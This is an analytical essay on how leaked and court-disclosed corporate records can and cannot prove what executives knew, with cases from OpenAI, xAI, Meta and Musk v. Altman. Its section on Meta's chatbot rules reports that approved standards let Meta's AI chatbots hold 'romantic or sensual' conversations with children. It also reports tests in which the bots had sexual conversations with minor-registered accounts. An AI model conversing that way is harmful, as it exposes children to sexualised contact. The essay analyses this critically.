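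The public record suggests that OpenAI had at least one reason for the removal besides non-use, probably one involving legal advice. Its lawyers told Wang that the 2024 letters were not "intended to describe all the reasons for the removal". Wang also wrote that the messages were "likely probative of willfulness", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit* (2025). Stein reversed her over waiver, not over her description of the messages, so a historian can still give that description some weight. But "probative" means only that the messages bear on the question, not that anyone at OpenAI believed the company was breaking the law.

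### xAI's disappearing messages

Courts can draw stronger conclusions from deleted messages than from privileged ones, but only under strict conditions. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, rewritten in 2015, applies when a party loses electronic records that it should have kept for a current or foreseeable lawsuit. The party must have failed to take reasonable steps to keep the records, and they must be impossible to restore or replace. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures to cure the harm. The judge may tell jurors to presume that the lost messages were unfavourable, or end the case, only after finding that the party intended to deprive its opponent of them, not that it was merely careless, even grossly so.

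If Larkspur's makers had always deleted chats after thirty days, and the launch chats were deleted before anyone could foresee a lawsuit, the rule would not apply. But a head of product who turned on automatic deletion the day after the family's lawyer wrote would be in serious trouble.

X and xAI sued OpenAI in August 2025 over its iPhone deal. In a February 2026 brief, OpenAI (2026) accused xAI of "systematic and intentional destruction of documents". Its main evidence was a sworn declaration by xAI's former finance chief, who worked there from April to July 2025. According to the declaration, the finance chief and Musk communicated about business only through the messaging services Signal and XChat, and Musk set the messages to disappear within a week. OpenAI argued that Musk must have foreseen a lawsuit by then, because he had publicly attacked the iPhone deal in June 2024.

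OpenAI had also asked X and xAI to admit that their executives used disappearing messages to discuss matters relevant to the case. The companies replied that they were not currently aware of any such messages. OpenAI's lawyers pointed out that messages designed to disappear would leave no record.

The finance chief now works for OpenAI, which is a reason for caution, but the declaration is sworn and specific. It also has some independent support. In an earlier case, a Delaware court found in 2022 that people whose records Musk had to produce had probably let relevant Signal messages auto-delete.

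The evidence of intent is weaker. The finance chief said that xAI's executives made messages disappear sooner "the more sensitive the information" was. OpenAI's lawyers inferred from this that employees had recognised the "litigation sensitivity" of their messages, but "sensitive" could equally describe trade secrets. The finance chief also said that Musk chose short settings "to ensure that communications were not preserved". That comes closer to what Rule 37(e) requires, but it is one person's understanding of Musk's purpose, and Musk may have wanted to keep no records without intending to deprive an opponent of evidence.

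On 13 May 2026, ruling on a later motion, the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas ordered X and xAI to produce relevant documents from Musk's accounts at Tesla and SpaceX. It also gave them until 3 June to finish producing XChat and text messages, which suggests that some of those messages had survived. According to 9to5Mac, Judge Mark Pittman later upheld the order because there was "reason to believe" that Musk might be conducting X or xAI business from those accounts. The May order contained no finding that xAI had destroyed evidence. X and xAI resolved their claims against Apple in September but continued the case against OpenAI (Katz, 2026, *Elon Musk's X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims*).

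Records can also be missing because nobody had to look for them. In the same May order, Ray made Apple search the files of its software chief, Craig Federighi, but not those of Tim Cook, then its chief executive. X and xAI had not shown that Cook was likely to have unique evidence. If the trial exhibits contain few emails from Cook's files, readers can infer little from that about what he knew.

### Proof in court and probability in history

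A court decides whether the admissible evidence proves every part of a legal claim against a particular defendant. Prosecutors must prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, while most civil claims need only be more likely true than not. Historians ask what most probably happened. They can use hearsay and leaks, give them the weight they deserve, and answer "probably" or "we can't tell". They can also revise their conclusions when new documents turn up.

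A historian and a jury can disagree without either being wrong. A historian who believed the former teller could conclude that Patricia Murphy probably knew McDonough's withdrawals were reportable. The jury could accept that and still acquit her, because the charge required wilful help and proof beyond reasonable doubt.

The same thing can happen in a civil case. Suppose a computer log proves that exactly one of the four people in Larkspur's launch group opened the team lead's email, but not which one. With no other evidence, each has a 25% chance of being the reader. A historian can write that someone in the launch group read the warning. A court may also treat the company as warned, because that person was its employee. But if the claim depends on whether one named member knew that a public statement was false, the family will lose.

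Courts and historians may also see different evidence. The jury in *Grimshaw* never saw the Pinto memo, which historians can study. Wang has read OpenAI messages that historians may never see. Lawyers can cross-examine a witness while memories are fresh, whereas a historian may have only the transcript.

For these reasons, a verdict for or against a company doesn't prove whether any one person there knew. To interpret a verdict, a reader needs the judge's instructions to the jury. SAIC's jurors could have relied on what individual employees knew or on the employees' combined knowledge, so we can't infer from their verdict whether anyone at the company realised that its claims were false.

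## Meta: leaked research slides and leaked chatbot rules

The 2021 Meta leak has been checked more thoroughly than most, because lawsuits later forced the company to hand over records that the whistleblower never copied. Meta owns Instagram and Facebook, and was itself called Facebook until October 2021. The most quoted record in the leak is a 2019 slide with the claim that Instagram worsens body image for one in three teenage girls. In 2025 a second leak exposed the company's rules on what its AI chatbots could say to children.

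### How Frances Haugen chose the documents

Haugen joined the company in 2019 as a product manager working on political misinformation. She began talking to Jeff Horwitz, a reporter at The Wall Street Journal, in December 2020, when the company dissolved her team. The following spring she learned that she could not keep her job while living in Puerto Rico, and she spent her last three weeks at the company collecting as many documents as she could. She photographed her screen with a phone. Her legal team said downloads or screenshots would have been more likely to arouse suspicion, according to Business Report's *This is how Facebook whistle-blower Frances Haugen took documents from Facebook*.

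Much of what Haugen photographed was unrelated to her own job. In a conversation published by Hendrix (2022), *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen and WSJ Reporter Jeff Horwitz Reflect*, Horwitz recalled her opening a slideshow that Instagram's leaders had prepared for Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, although she had never worked on Instagram. Horwitz said he never asked for particular documents but admitted pushing her, and Haugen said his questions taught her "where the hunger was for information". His sense of what the public wanted to know therefore influenced which documents she collected before anyone had written a story.

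Haugen told Horwitz that her real concern was countries where most people use the internet mainly through Facebook and where the company spent least on safety, so the resulting file was still not compiled to prove one point about teenagers.

Haugen's lawyers gave unredacted copies to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what companies tell investors, and redacted copies to Congress. The Journal began its series on 13 September 2021. According to Deccan Herald's *Inside the big Facebook leak*, Haugen offered the redacted papers on 7 October to a group that grew to include 17 other American news outlets, which made the Journal's editors uncomfortable. A European group also received the documents, which these outlets called the Facebook Papers.

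Haugen's lawyers had removed the names of junior employees, so reporters could not contact those people for comment, as Cameron and Wodinsky pointed out in *Yes, There Are More Facebook Papers. Yes, It's a Lot*. The redactions protected staff, but they also kept readers from finding out who had written many of the posts or what the writers could have seen.

The size of the leak is uncertain. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reports that a Harvard laboratory received about 20,000 images, which made up more than 800 documents. The laboratory opened them to registered users in October 2023 as a searchable collection called FBarchive. Harvard Magazine (2024) described screenshots of more than 20,000 documents. The smaller count is probably right, because Haugen photographed documents one screen at a time. If so, the larger count overstates the number of documents about 25-fold.

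### One in three of which girls?

The slide comes from a presentation of November 2019 about how Instagram's users cope with hard moments in life. It summarises a survey of 22,410 users aged 13 to over 65 in six countries, according to *Case Study on Online Youth Harms* (2023), a Harvard working paper based on the archive. Facebook's *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1*, the company's own copy of the slides with added comments, explains how the survey worked:

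1. Each person answered six randomly chosen yes-or-no questions about whether they had gone through a particular difficulty in the past 30 days, such as loneliness or trouble with body image. The questions covered life in general, not just Instagram.
2. Anyone who answered yes at least once received follow-up questions about one of those difficulties.
3. One follow-up question asked whether Instagram had made the difficulty better or worse. It offered five answers, from "a lot better" to "a lot worse", which the researchers merged into three.

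The "one in three" is therefore a share of the teenage girls who had already reported trouble with body image. Fewer than 150 girls across all six countries answered the follow-up question. Meta's head of research reported in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (Raychoudhury, 2021) that 22% of them said Instagram made things better and 45.5% said it made no difference. That leaves 32.5%, or at most 48 girls, who said it made things worse. Even a random sample of 150 would have a margin of error of about 7.5 percentage points, and this sample wasn't random. The slide also didn't show how many of these girls felt a lot worse and how many only a little, because the researchers had merged those answers.

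The famous line about girls was the second half of a contrast. *Research on Instagram and teens*, by the campaign group Fairplay, gives the headings of two consecutive pages in its notes on the presentation. The first is "Instagram is more likely to make things better than worse". The second begins with "but" and continues with the famous line.

Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman (2021), in *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show*, quoted only the second half, but added that the slide summarised research on "teen girls who experience the issues". Raychoudhury complained that the Journal had not made this explicit. The article does include those words, though a reader could easily miss them under that headline. It also left out how few girls had answered and how many said that Instagram helped.

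The same article may have used the survey twice. It first quoted a March 2020 presentation reporting that Instagram made 32% of teenage girls feel worse when they felt bad about their bodies. That figure is so close to 32.5% that it probably comes from the same few girls, but a reader would naturally count two findings.

On 29 September 2021, the day before one of its executives faced a Senate hearing, Facebook released the slides with comments on almost every page. It called the heading's causal language "myopic" and warned that the answers did not represent Instagram's users in general. It also pointed out that asking people how an app affected them cannot establish that the app had that effect. In notes on a second set of slides, Facebook explained that such summaries often served to organise discussion among colleagues and did not give definitive conclusions.

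The company's technical criticisms are sound, but it wrote them nearly two years after the presentation, ahead of a Senate hearing, so they are poor evidence of what anyone thought in 2019. Some of the comments contradict the researchers' stated purpose for the study. Raychoudhury also used the same survey to argue that girls found Instagram more helpful than harmful on 11 of 12 issues, which the sample can't support if it is too small and skewed to show harm.

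Together, the two versions of the slide show that by November 2019 researchers at Meta had found that about a third of a small group of girls who already disliked their bodies thought Instagram made this worse. The researchers considered the finding important enough to put in a heading. They had recorded a risk and, judging by the words "we make", probably believed it was real. The slide doesn't show, however, that Instagram harmed a third of teenage girls.

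### Better evidence in the same leak

Two larger surveys in Haugen's papers would have made a stronger case. The *Case Study* describes one from April 2020 of 36,000 teenagers in the United States, Britain and India. In it, 37% of girls said that other people's Instagram posts often or very often made them feel worse about their body or appearance. The other, from February 2021, covered 50,590 people in ten countries, and 37% of teenage girls said they often or always saw posts that had this effect. Both percentages include all the girls surveyed, whether or not they had already reported a problem.

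Both surveys still rely on self-reports. In the second, 23% of users said they often or always saw posts that made them feel better about their bodies. Even so, someone trying to establish what Meta knew in 2021 should start with these surveys rather than the 2019 slide, which probably became famous because its line about girls was short and sounded like an admission.

The leak also contains some evidence about who received the research. Wells and colleagues reported that top executives had reviewed it and that a 2020 presentation to Zuckerberg cited it. Zuckerberg therefore probably knew the general findings, but this doesn't establish that he saw the slide about girls.

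Managers weighed the research in a decision about Project Daisy, an experiment in hiding the number of likes on a post. Instagram tried the change on 12% of its users for six weeks in late 2019. Revenue fell by about 1%, with a margin of error almost as large. People cared less about likes, and a separate study found that the change reduced negative comparison with others by 2%. But a slide for Zuckerberg read, "We didn't observe movements in overall well-being measures".

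In March 2020, the researchers tentatively recommended launching the feature, calling it "a judgment call" and citing the enthusiasm of journalists and policymakers. Instagram launched it 14 months later as an option that users had to turn on. The results partly support both Wells and colleagues, who wrote that the experiment hadn't improved life for teenagers, and the *Case Study*, which credited it with positive effects on their well-being.

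The *Case Study* also concludes that the company protected its commercial interests. One internal document did list blocking the launch as an option, because the change had missed its commercial targets. This shows that the company considered money, but it doesn't establish why Instagram waited or made the feature optional.

Zuckerberg told Congress in March 2021 that the research he had seen indicated social apps "can have positive mental-health benefits". In May, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, told reporters that the app's effect on teenagers' well-being was probably "quite small". Zuckerberg's statement was true, since Meta had also found benefits in its surveys, but like the chemical companies' presentation on vinyl chloride, it left out the worrying findings.

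The best evidence of concealment in the 2021 reporting is the company's reply to two senators, which shows that it withheld research, whether or not the surveys were any good. In August 2021, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn asked Zuckerberg to release the company's research on young people's mental health. The company replied with six pages that included none of its own studies, and said it kept such work confidential to encourage frank discussion among staff.

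### What the lawsuits added

States, school districts and families sued Meta, and their lawyers obtained records that Haugen could not have accessed, some of them about Zuckerberg's decisions. The *Case Study*, citing CNN, describes a 2019 proposal to disable filters that make faces look more conventionally beautiful. Mosseri, several other executives and outside advisers backed it, but Zuckerberg rejected it. In August 2021 he also turned down a request for more investment to address addiction, self-harm and bullying, on the grounds that staffing was "too constrained".

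These records strengthen the 2021 reading considerably, because they show who decided, what the alternative was and how he answered, but they also complicate it. According to a complaint by the state of Massachusetts, Zuckerberg refused the filter proposal in April 2020, saying that users wanted the filters and that he had seen no data showing harm. Meta's studies of selfies and filters in Haugen's papers date from August 2020 and January 2021. That is too late to prove that he ignored them in April, but they make it harder to defend keeping the filters afterwards.

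A filing by school districts, unsealed in November 2025, accused Meta of deliberately designing ineffective safety features for young people and of stalling efforts to stop predators from contacting them, according to Biometric Update's *Meta shuts down research showing its platforms are bad for mental health*. The filing also described Project Mercury, a 2020 study in which people stopped using Facebook for a week and then reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project. The plaintiffs said the company had buried evidence that its product caused harm, while Meta said the study's method was flawed.

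Project Mercury matters because Meta's main defence in 2021 was that its surveys had never measured cause and effect. Having people stop using the app comes much closer to measuring it. One weakness is that the participants knew they had given up Facebook and may have expected to feel better. The study also tested Facebook, not Instagram, so it cannot support the one-in-three claim. Judging the study would require its full text and the messages about ending it, not only the plaintiffs' account.

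Meta's later research also improved on the 2019 survey by comparing what teenagers felt with what Instagram had shown them. In a study from the 2023–24 school year, researchers surveyed 1,149 teenagers, according to the Oman Observer. Posts bordering on eating-disorder content made up 10.5% of what was seen by the 223 who said Instagram often made them feel bad about their bodies, against 3.3% for the others. The complaints therefore matched a real difference in what the app showed. But the posts and the unhappiness could each increase the other, since unhappy teenagers may look for such posts, and one of the leaked studies had already found that people who sought them were served more over time.

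Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer, provided clearer evidence that a warning reached Meta's top executives. In October 2021 he emailed Zuckerberg and other executives survey results on how often teenagers received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram. Because the email has a date and a named author and recipients, Zuckerberg's later statements are much easier to judge. The email can't show what Zuckerberg knew when he spoke to Congress in March 2021.

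### The 2026 trials

The first verdict came in New Mexico on 24 March 2026, after a trial of nearly seven weeks. Jurors saw many internal messages and reports, and had to decide whether specific public statements by Zuckerberg and others had misled users, according to WTOP's *New Mexico jury finds Meta violated consumer protection law* (2026). The jury found that Meta had violated the state's Unfair Practices Act and ordered it to pay $375 million. In August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid added $567 million, most of it to fund treatment for young people. Ortutay and Yu (2026), in *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M*, reported that Meta would appeal. In their summary, the jury found that Meta knowingly harmed children's mental health and concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation.

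The verdict supports the 2021 reporting in general, but the concealment it found was about a different subject. The 2021 headline was about body image, on which the slide was weak evidence. The jury found that Meta had concealed information about sexual exploitation, which the slide does not mention.

The size of the penalty also doesn't measure how much anyone knew. *US state court fines Meta for violating New Mexico consumer protection law* (JURIST, 2026) gives the maximum as $5,000 per violation, so $375 million implies at least 75,000 violations. Speaking for the winning side, the state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, said afterwards that Meta's executives had "lied to the public about what they knew". As in the SAIC case, the verdict was against the company and doesn't identify who knew.

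A day later, a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become hooked on their services as a child, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, so a company can be negligent about a danger it should have noticed but didn't. On its own, this finding is therefore weaker evidence of what the companies knew than the New Mexico finding. Meta appealed in July, according to the Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

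The largest case ended without a verdict. A coalition of state attorneys general accused Meta of designing its platforms to encourage compulsive use by young people and of illegally collecting data from children under 13. Béjar testified on the first day (The Irish Times, *Ex-Meta staffer testifies daughter, 14, was prey on Instagram*, 2026). About a week later, on 26 August, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and strengthen its protections for children, settling claims by 47 states (PBS News, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). The sum shows that Meta thought continuing the case could cost it a great deal. A company might reach that view because its files are damning or because it fears how a jury would read them, so the settlement doesn't establish what Meta knew.

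### The chatbot rules

In August 2025 Horwitz, by then at Reuters, reported on a leaked Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document, more than 200 pages long, defined which replies staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's chatbots. Horwitz reported that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the company's chief ethicist, had approved it.

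Under the section on users who describe themselves as children, it was acceptable to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". A sample reply told a child that their body was "a work of art". The rules did forbid replies that described a child under 13 as sexually desirable. eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children* adds that an acceptable reply was not necessarily "ideal or even preferable", so the document set the limits of what trainers should allow, not what they should aim for.

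Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. It said it had removed the passages allowing chatbots to flirt and role-play romantically with children, but only after Reuters asked about them, according to Global News. It also said including them was an error. In *Letter to Meta on AI chatbots*, Senator Ed Markey called it "inexplicable" that this had ever happened.

The approved chatbot rules are much stronger evidence of Meta's position than the one-in-three slide, because approving a rule is itself a decision. The slide shows what some researchers found, and readers still have to establish that a manager read it, believed it and acted on it. The approvals show that the rules reached people with authority. Meta removed the passages after Reuters asked about them, which shows that they were still in the standards in August 2025. Readers also don't need to work out a sample size or a denominator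 to interpret the rules.

The rules also concerned what Meta's own product would say. In Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025), Stanford law professor Evelyn Douek distinguished between a platform letting a user post troubling material and producing it itself. Meta could argue that it had failed to catch a user's post, but it couldn't say that about sample replies in its own training rules. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, observed that such documents are some of the best descriptions of how these systems should behave.

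How much the claim of error helps Meta depends on what the error was. A lawyer could sign a 200-page document without reading every example, so approval of the whole doesn't prove that each approver accepted the passage on children. But someone wrote a section about children and supplied sample replies, which is hard to explain as an accident. The most plausible innocent explanation is that the drafters made a bad choice and senior reviewers missed it. Earlier drafts, reviewers' comments and the messages approving the document could confirm or refute this, but Meta has not published them.

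Even if Meta wrote the rule deliberately, that would reveal little about how its chatbots behaved in practice. Contractors may have ignored the rule or applied it more strictly, and a chatbot can behave differently from its training instructions. The rules also don't show how many children had such conversations. Evidence of what happened has to come from contractors' ratings, chat logs or tests. The Journal reported in April 2025 that Meta's chatbots had held sexual conversations with test accounts registered to minors, which shows that such conversations were possible. Meta dismissed the tests as contrived, and they can't show how often real children had these conversations.

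The rules are also weaker evidence than the slide of what Meta knew about possible harm. While the slide shows that researchers had noticed one, the rules show what Meta permitted, but not whether the people who approved them had any evidence that romantic conversations with a chatbot would hurt a child. To establish that, a reader would need a warning that someone at Meta sent to one of the approvers before the approval.

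## Musk v. Altman: a private journal and a board memo as evidence

The lawsuit *Musk v. Altman* made public two OpenAI records that had almost no readers, unlike Meta's slides and chatbot rules, which were working documents with many readers. Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, kept a private journal in 2017 while the founders argued over the organisation's future. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, wrote a memo for three directors that accused Sam Altman, the chief executive, of lying. Both records sound candid, and outsiders can test them better than most such records because OpenAI published longer extracts from the journal and lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath about his sources.

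Elon Musk, Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015. Musk left the board in 2018 and sued in 2024. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), he had put in $38 million and accused Altman and Brockman of turning to moneymaking without his knowledge. In January 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers decided that his claims, including fraud and unjust enrichment, had enough evidence for a trial (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *How OpenAI may face a Day of Reckoning in the tort lawsuit*, 2026). The court unsealed thousands of pages that month, including partial depositions of most of the main figures (Heath, *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

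On 18 May 2026, nine jurors in Oakland took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. According to Fortune (2026), the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact and the jury had plenty of evidence for its answer. In late November, 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026), a Chinese preview of the next trial between Musk's companies and OpenAI, still listed the case as a defeat for Musk and mentioned no ruling on an appeal.

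In *Diary of OpenAI co-founder threatens trouble in looming US trial against Musk*, Swift (2026) had expected the journal to be a major problem for the defendants, but the verdict doesn't tell us what the journal proves. The verdict form, reproduced by The Decoder (2026), shows that the jurors answered only the questions about time limits. OpenAI had argued that any harm took place before 2021, according to The American Bazaar. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told the Daily Journal that there was "no finding on breach of charitable trust", which is correct, but it also means that his side didn't prove the breach.

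### How each side quoted the journal

OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), a blog post of 16 January, compares several quotations from Musk's court filing with longer versions of Brockman's notes. The comparison most damaging to the filing concerns a call in September 2017. Musk's lawyers wrote that he had insisted OpenAI remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor". In the notes, Musk wants to work out how to "transition from non-profit to something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor", and suggests a B-corp (by which the founders meant a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter) or a C-corp (an ordinary American company). By writing "remain", the lawyers presented a proposal to change the nonprofit as a defence of it.

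The longer notes still partly support Musk's case. He also said on the call that the nonprofit "should still exist in some form", and that keeping the moral high ground was "absolutely vital". A donor can agree to one for-profit company and object to a different one that his partners build later. In their sentence, the lawyers also quoted him as wanting any new entity to support the nonprofit's mission. Those words do not appear in the notes OpenAI printed, so the notes can't refute them.

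Musk's lawyers wrote that his co-founders "secretly had other plans", and cited Brockman's note of 6 November 2017, written after a breakfast with Sutskever: "conclusion is we truly want the b-corp". Brockman then wrote that they also wanted to get back to work, and that it was "not super clear how we get there". Earlier in the notes, Sutskever calls his preferences "not set in stone" and thinks he could be happy in a nonprofit.

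With those lines restored, the entry shows that Brockman had a preference but no settled plan. The preference was real, and the extra lines don't weaken the word "truly". The journal doesn't show whether the preference was a secret. OpenAI says the founders shared their thinking with Musk and his key staff, but its post doesn't include a message in which they did so.

The most damaging paragraph in the filing combines three more fragments from notes that OpenAI dates to the same day. Musk's lawyers introduced them by saying that Brockman "privately fretted about concealing their plans from Musk".

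In the first fragment, Brockman writes that they "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". In the next line, which the lawyers left out, he drafts what to say instead, looking for a statement that would be true: "right now we have these concerns, we want to see the fundraising landscape". OpenAI adds that "committed" referred to particular terms. Shivon Zilis, Musk's liaison to OpenAI, had said in October that Musk wanted two more board seats, a promise from Brockman and Sutskever not to quit for a time, and an agreement not to poach staff. OpenAI says they never accepted. OpenAI gave this explanation in 2026, but it fits the lines, and the fragment is poor evidence that Brockman planned to deceive anyone and better evidence that he knew how breaking a promise would look.

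The second fragment is more damaging to OpenAI. Brockman predicts that if they turn OpenAI into a for-profit there will be a nasty fight, and that Musk's "story will correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end". By writing "correctly", Brockman agrees with Musk's complaint in advance rather than only imagining it. He ends the sentence by saying what they had not been honest about, which was still wanting the for-profit, "just without him". The filing's quotation omits those last three words.

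Those three words help both sides. They suggest that Musk already knew about a for-profit plan that included him, which weakens the claim that he donated thinking OpenAI would stay a pure charity. They also suggest that what the others were hiding was their wish to exclude him. A few lines earlier, OpenAI's version includes the sentence "the true answer is that we want him out", which is as awkward as anything in the filing's paragraph.

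The last fragment made the headlines. Brockman writes that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him" by converting it to a B-corp without Musk, and that this would be "pretty morally bankrupt". The longer version shows that he wrote this after a meeting with Musk that he thought had gone as well as it could. He was judging something he had not done, so the passage is an admission only if he later did it.

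OpenAI began setting up a for-profit business in 2019, the year after Musk left the board. According to OpenAI, Musk said when he left that he supported its effort to raise billions of dollars and only doubted that it would succeed. If so, the 2019 company is not obviously the theft that Brockman had in mind, though it might be if the others had misled Musk about their intentions before he left. The jury could have helped settle whether they had, but it did not reach that question.

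### OpenAI's own cuts

OpenAI accused Musk of cherry-picking, but its version is also an excerpt chosen by a party to the lawsuit. A bracketed ellipsis falls between the second fragment and the account of the meeting, just where Brockman's mood changes. Readers can't tell whether OpenAI removed a sentence or several pages. Its commentary also quotes single lines from elsewhere in the entry, such as Sutskever's feeling that "we morally should not be kicking elon out", without the surrounding text.

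OpenAI also put the parts it wanted readers to notice in red. Musk's side had done much the same. At the end of Sutskever's deposition in October 2025, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy complained that many of the exhibits Molo had shown the witness were already highlighted, and Molo agreed that the highlighting was not in the originals. Highlighting can steer a witness or a blog reader towards particular sentences even when the text is accurate.

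Under the completeness rule, OpenAI could have asked for the surrounding lines when Musk's lawyers quoted the journal to the jury. That would make the quotation fairer, but a historian would want the whole entry and the entries before and after it. Brockman's entries from the following weeks, when the founders tried to raise money for the nonprofit, would be a useful test of OpenAI's reading. If he kept writing about how to remove Musk, the fundraising would look like a way to stall.

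### What private notes can prove

People write in journals for several purposes at once, and Brockman's November notes contain at least four kinds of statement:

- A mood: "not feeling so great about all of this".
- A considered view: the "realization" that converting OpenAI without Musk would be wrong.
- An intention: his draft of the statement that they "must" make.
- Another person's words: Musk's complaint that other donors had contributed little.

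Notes are easiest to quote out of context where they record someone else's words. Brockman was writing down what Musk had said in the line "I'm very good at getting people to part with their money", but it looks like Brockman's own boast. OpenAI marked the passage in purple to show that the words were Musk's. Brockman used no quotation marks. He labelled some speakers in his notes of conversations, but in this passage only phrases such as "he was like" and "said, go ahead" show that someone else is talking.

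A journal entry is evidence of the writer's mood, but the mood may last only an hour. Brockman was gloomy before he wrote about the meeting and delighted afterwards. A stated intention is stronger evidence when the writer acts on it, so the draft statement would be strong evidence in OpenAI's favour if an email showed that Brockman sent Musk something like it. A considered view is stronger evidence if the writer repeats it. A single entry from November can't show that Brockman kept his view about stealing the nonprofit, or that Altman and Sutskever shared it.

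The journal is useful evidence mainly because of its timing. Brockman wrote it more than six years before Musk sued, apparently with no reader in mind, and he had little reason to flatter OpenAI or build a case against it. He could still have flattered himself, and someone who writes that a betrayal would be wrong may be resolving not to commit it or getting used to the idea.

The passages that Musk and OpenAI fought over concern who would own and control OpenAI and how it would raise money, not safety. The nearest thing to a safety remark in these records is in the September call, where Sutskever suggests that the mission could be to minimise existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival, by building friendly AI. He doesn't identify a danger in anything OpenAI had built. Gonzalez Rogers also ruled that existential risk was outside the scope of the trial.

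The notes are weak evidence that people who hid their plans from a donor would also hide a dangerous test result from the public. That inference rests on character, and the notes are from 2017, years before ChatGPT. They also show Brockman worrying about honesty at least as clearly as they show him falling short of it.

### A memo written for three readers

Sutskever's memo does touch on safety, but he was further from many of the events he described. The best guide to the memo is his deposition of 1 October 2025, parts of which a LessWrong forum user posted as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*. Someone who read only the memo would see a co-founder and board member state on the first page that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying", and would probably assume that Sutskever had witnessed the lying himself.

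The memo ran to 52 pages. Sutskever had already told three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, what he thought of Altman. One or all of them, most likely D'Angelo, then asked him to collect supporting screenshots. He thought the board should fire Altman, and he had been considering this for at least a year. He told Eddy that he had been waiting for most of the board to be "not obviously friendly with Sam".

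Sutskever sent the memo only to those three, in an email designed to disappear, because he was afraid it would leak. He kept it from Altman because he believed that Altman "would just find a way to make [the discussions] disappear". The memo was franker because it was secret. Sutskever had no public to impress, and there is little doubt that he believed what he wrote. But the secrecy also meant that Altman could not correct a mistake before the directors acted.

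Sutskever told Molo that he had been "pretty careful" and had tried to build up a picture from many small pieces of evidence. But most or all of the screenshots came from one person, Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. Eddy, who was defending Altman, took him through the memo claim by claim:

| Claim in the memo | Where Sutskever got it | Who else could have confirmed it |
|---|---|---|
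| Altman told Sutskever and the researcher Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run | His own dealings with Altman, at least for what Altman told him | Pachocki |
| Altman lied to Murati about executive Jason Kwon's opinion on a safety review | Murati, with screenshots | Kwon |
| Altman had to leave an earlier job, at the start-up investor Y Combinator, over similar behaviour | Murati, repeating a conversation with executive Brad Lightcap | Lightcap |
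| Altman set Murati and Daniela Amodei, a former colleague, against each other | Murati | Amodei |
| Altman subtly retaliated after Murati criticised him | Screenshots from Murati, including her review of Altman | Diane Yoon, who had attended meetings between the two |

Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon, Lightcap or Yoon about these claims. Asked why he had not approached the people he named, he said, "It didn't occur to me." He had "fully believed" what Murati told him. The Y Combinator claim passed through the most people. Lightcap apparently said something to Murati, who told Sutskever, who told the directors. All three may have repeated it honestly, but nobody in that chain had asked Y Combinator.

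Only the claim about Pachocki rests on something Sutskever had clearly experienced himself, and even there he knew directly only what Altman had told him. He had to rely on Pachocki for what Altman had told Pachocki. Inconsistent messages also aren't necessarily lies, since a chief executive can change his mind between two meetings or tell each person what he thinks they want to hear. Eddy asked Sutskever whether he had considered this lying, but Sutskever's lawyer objected and Sutskever never answered.

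Unlike rumour, a screenshot of a text that Altman sent preserves his own words, whoever passed it on. Murati's role still matters because she chose which messages Sutskever saw, and presumably where each screenshot began and ended. The memo also contained texts between Altman and Brockman. Sutskever thought these had come from Murati too, but he didn't explain how she had obtained them.

In fairness to Sutskever, the directors did not have to rely on him, because his memo gave them an easy way to check its claims. In several places he suggested people for them to talk to, including Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. He didn't know whether anyone had followed up on these suggestions and had not discussed it with the other directors. He later called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience.

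### The claim about GPT-4 Turbo

The claim most relevant to risk appeared under a heading that accused Altman of lying to Murati about Kwon's opinion of the DSB. This was the deployment safety board, which reviewed models before release. The model in question was GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4. The accusation raises four separate questions, and each needs different evidence:

1. What did Altman tell Murati? She could say, and a message from him would be better still.
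2. What did Kwon actually think? Only Kwon, or something Kwon wrote, could settle that.
3. Did GPT-4 Turbo go through the board? The board's own records should show it.
4. Was the model dangerous? That would take test results.

Sutskever could not answer any of the four from first-hand knowledge. He told Eddy that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the board. When she asked whether Altman had supported or opposed the review, he said that at the time he thought he knew, but "I knew it through secondhand knowledge". He said he had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge in such matters, but still thought second-hand knowledge could be very useful as "an invitation for further investigation".

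That is a sensible rule for anyone reading a leaked memo, but his answers were not a retraction. Eddy asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, and he said no. The transcript published on the forum is also incomplete, skipping from page 132 to 166 and from 169 to 300. Molo had questioned Sutskever about the same page of the memo earlier in the day, and Sutskever may have explained more in the missing pages.

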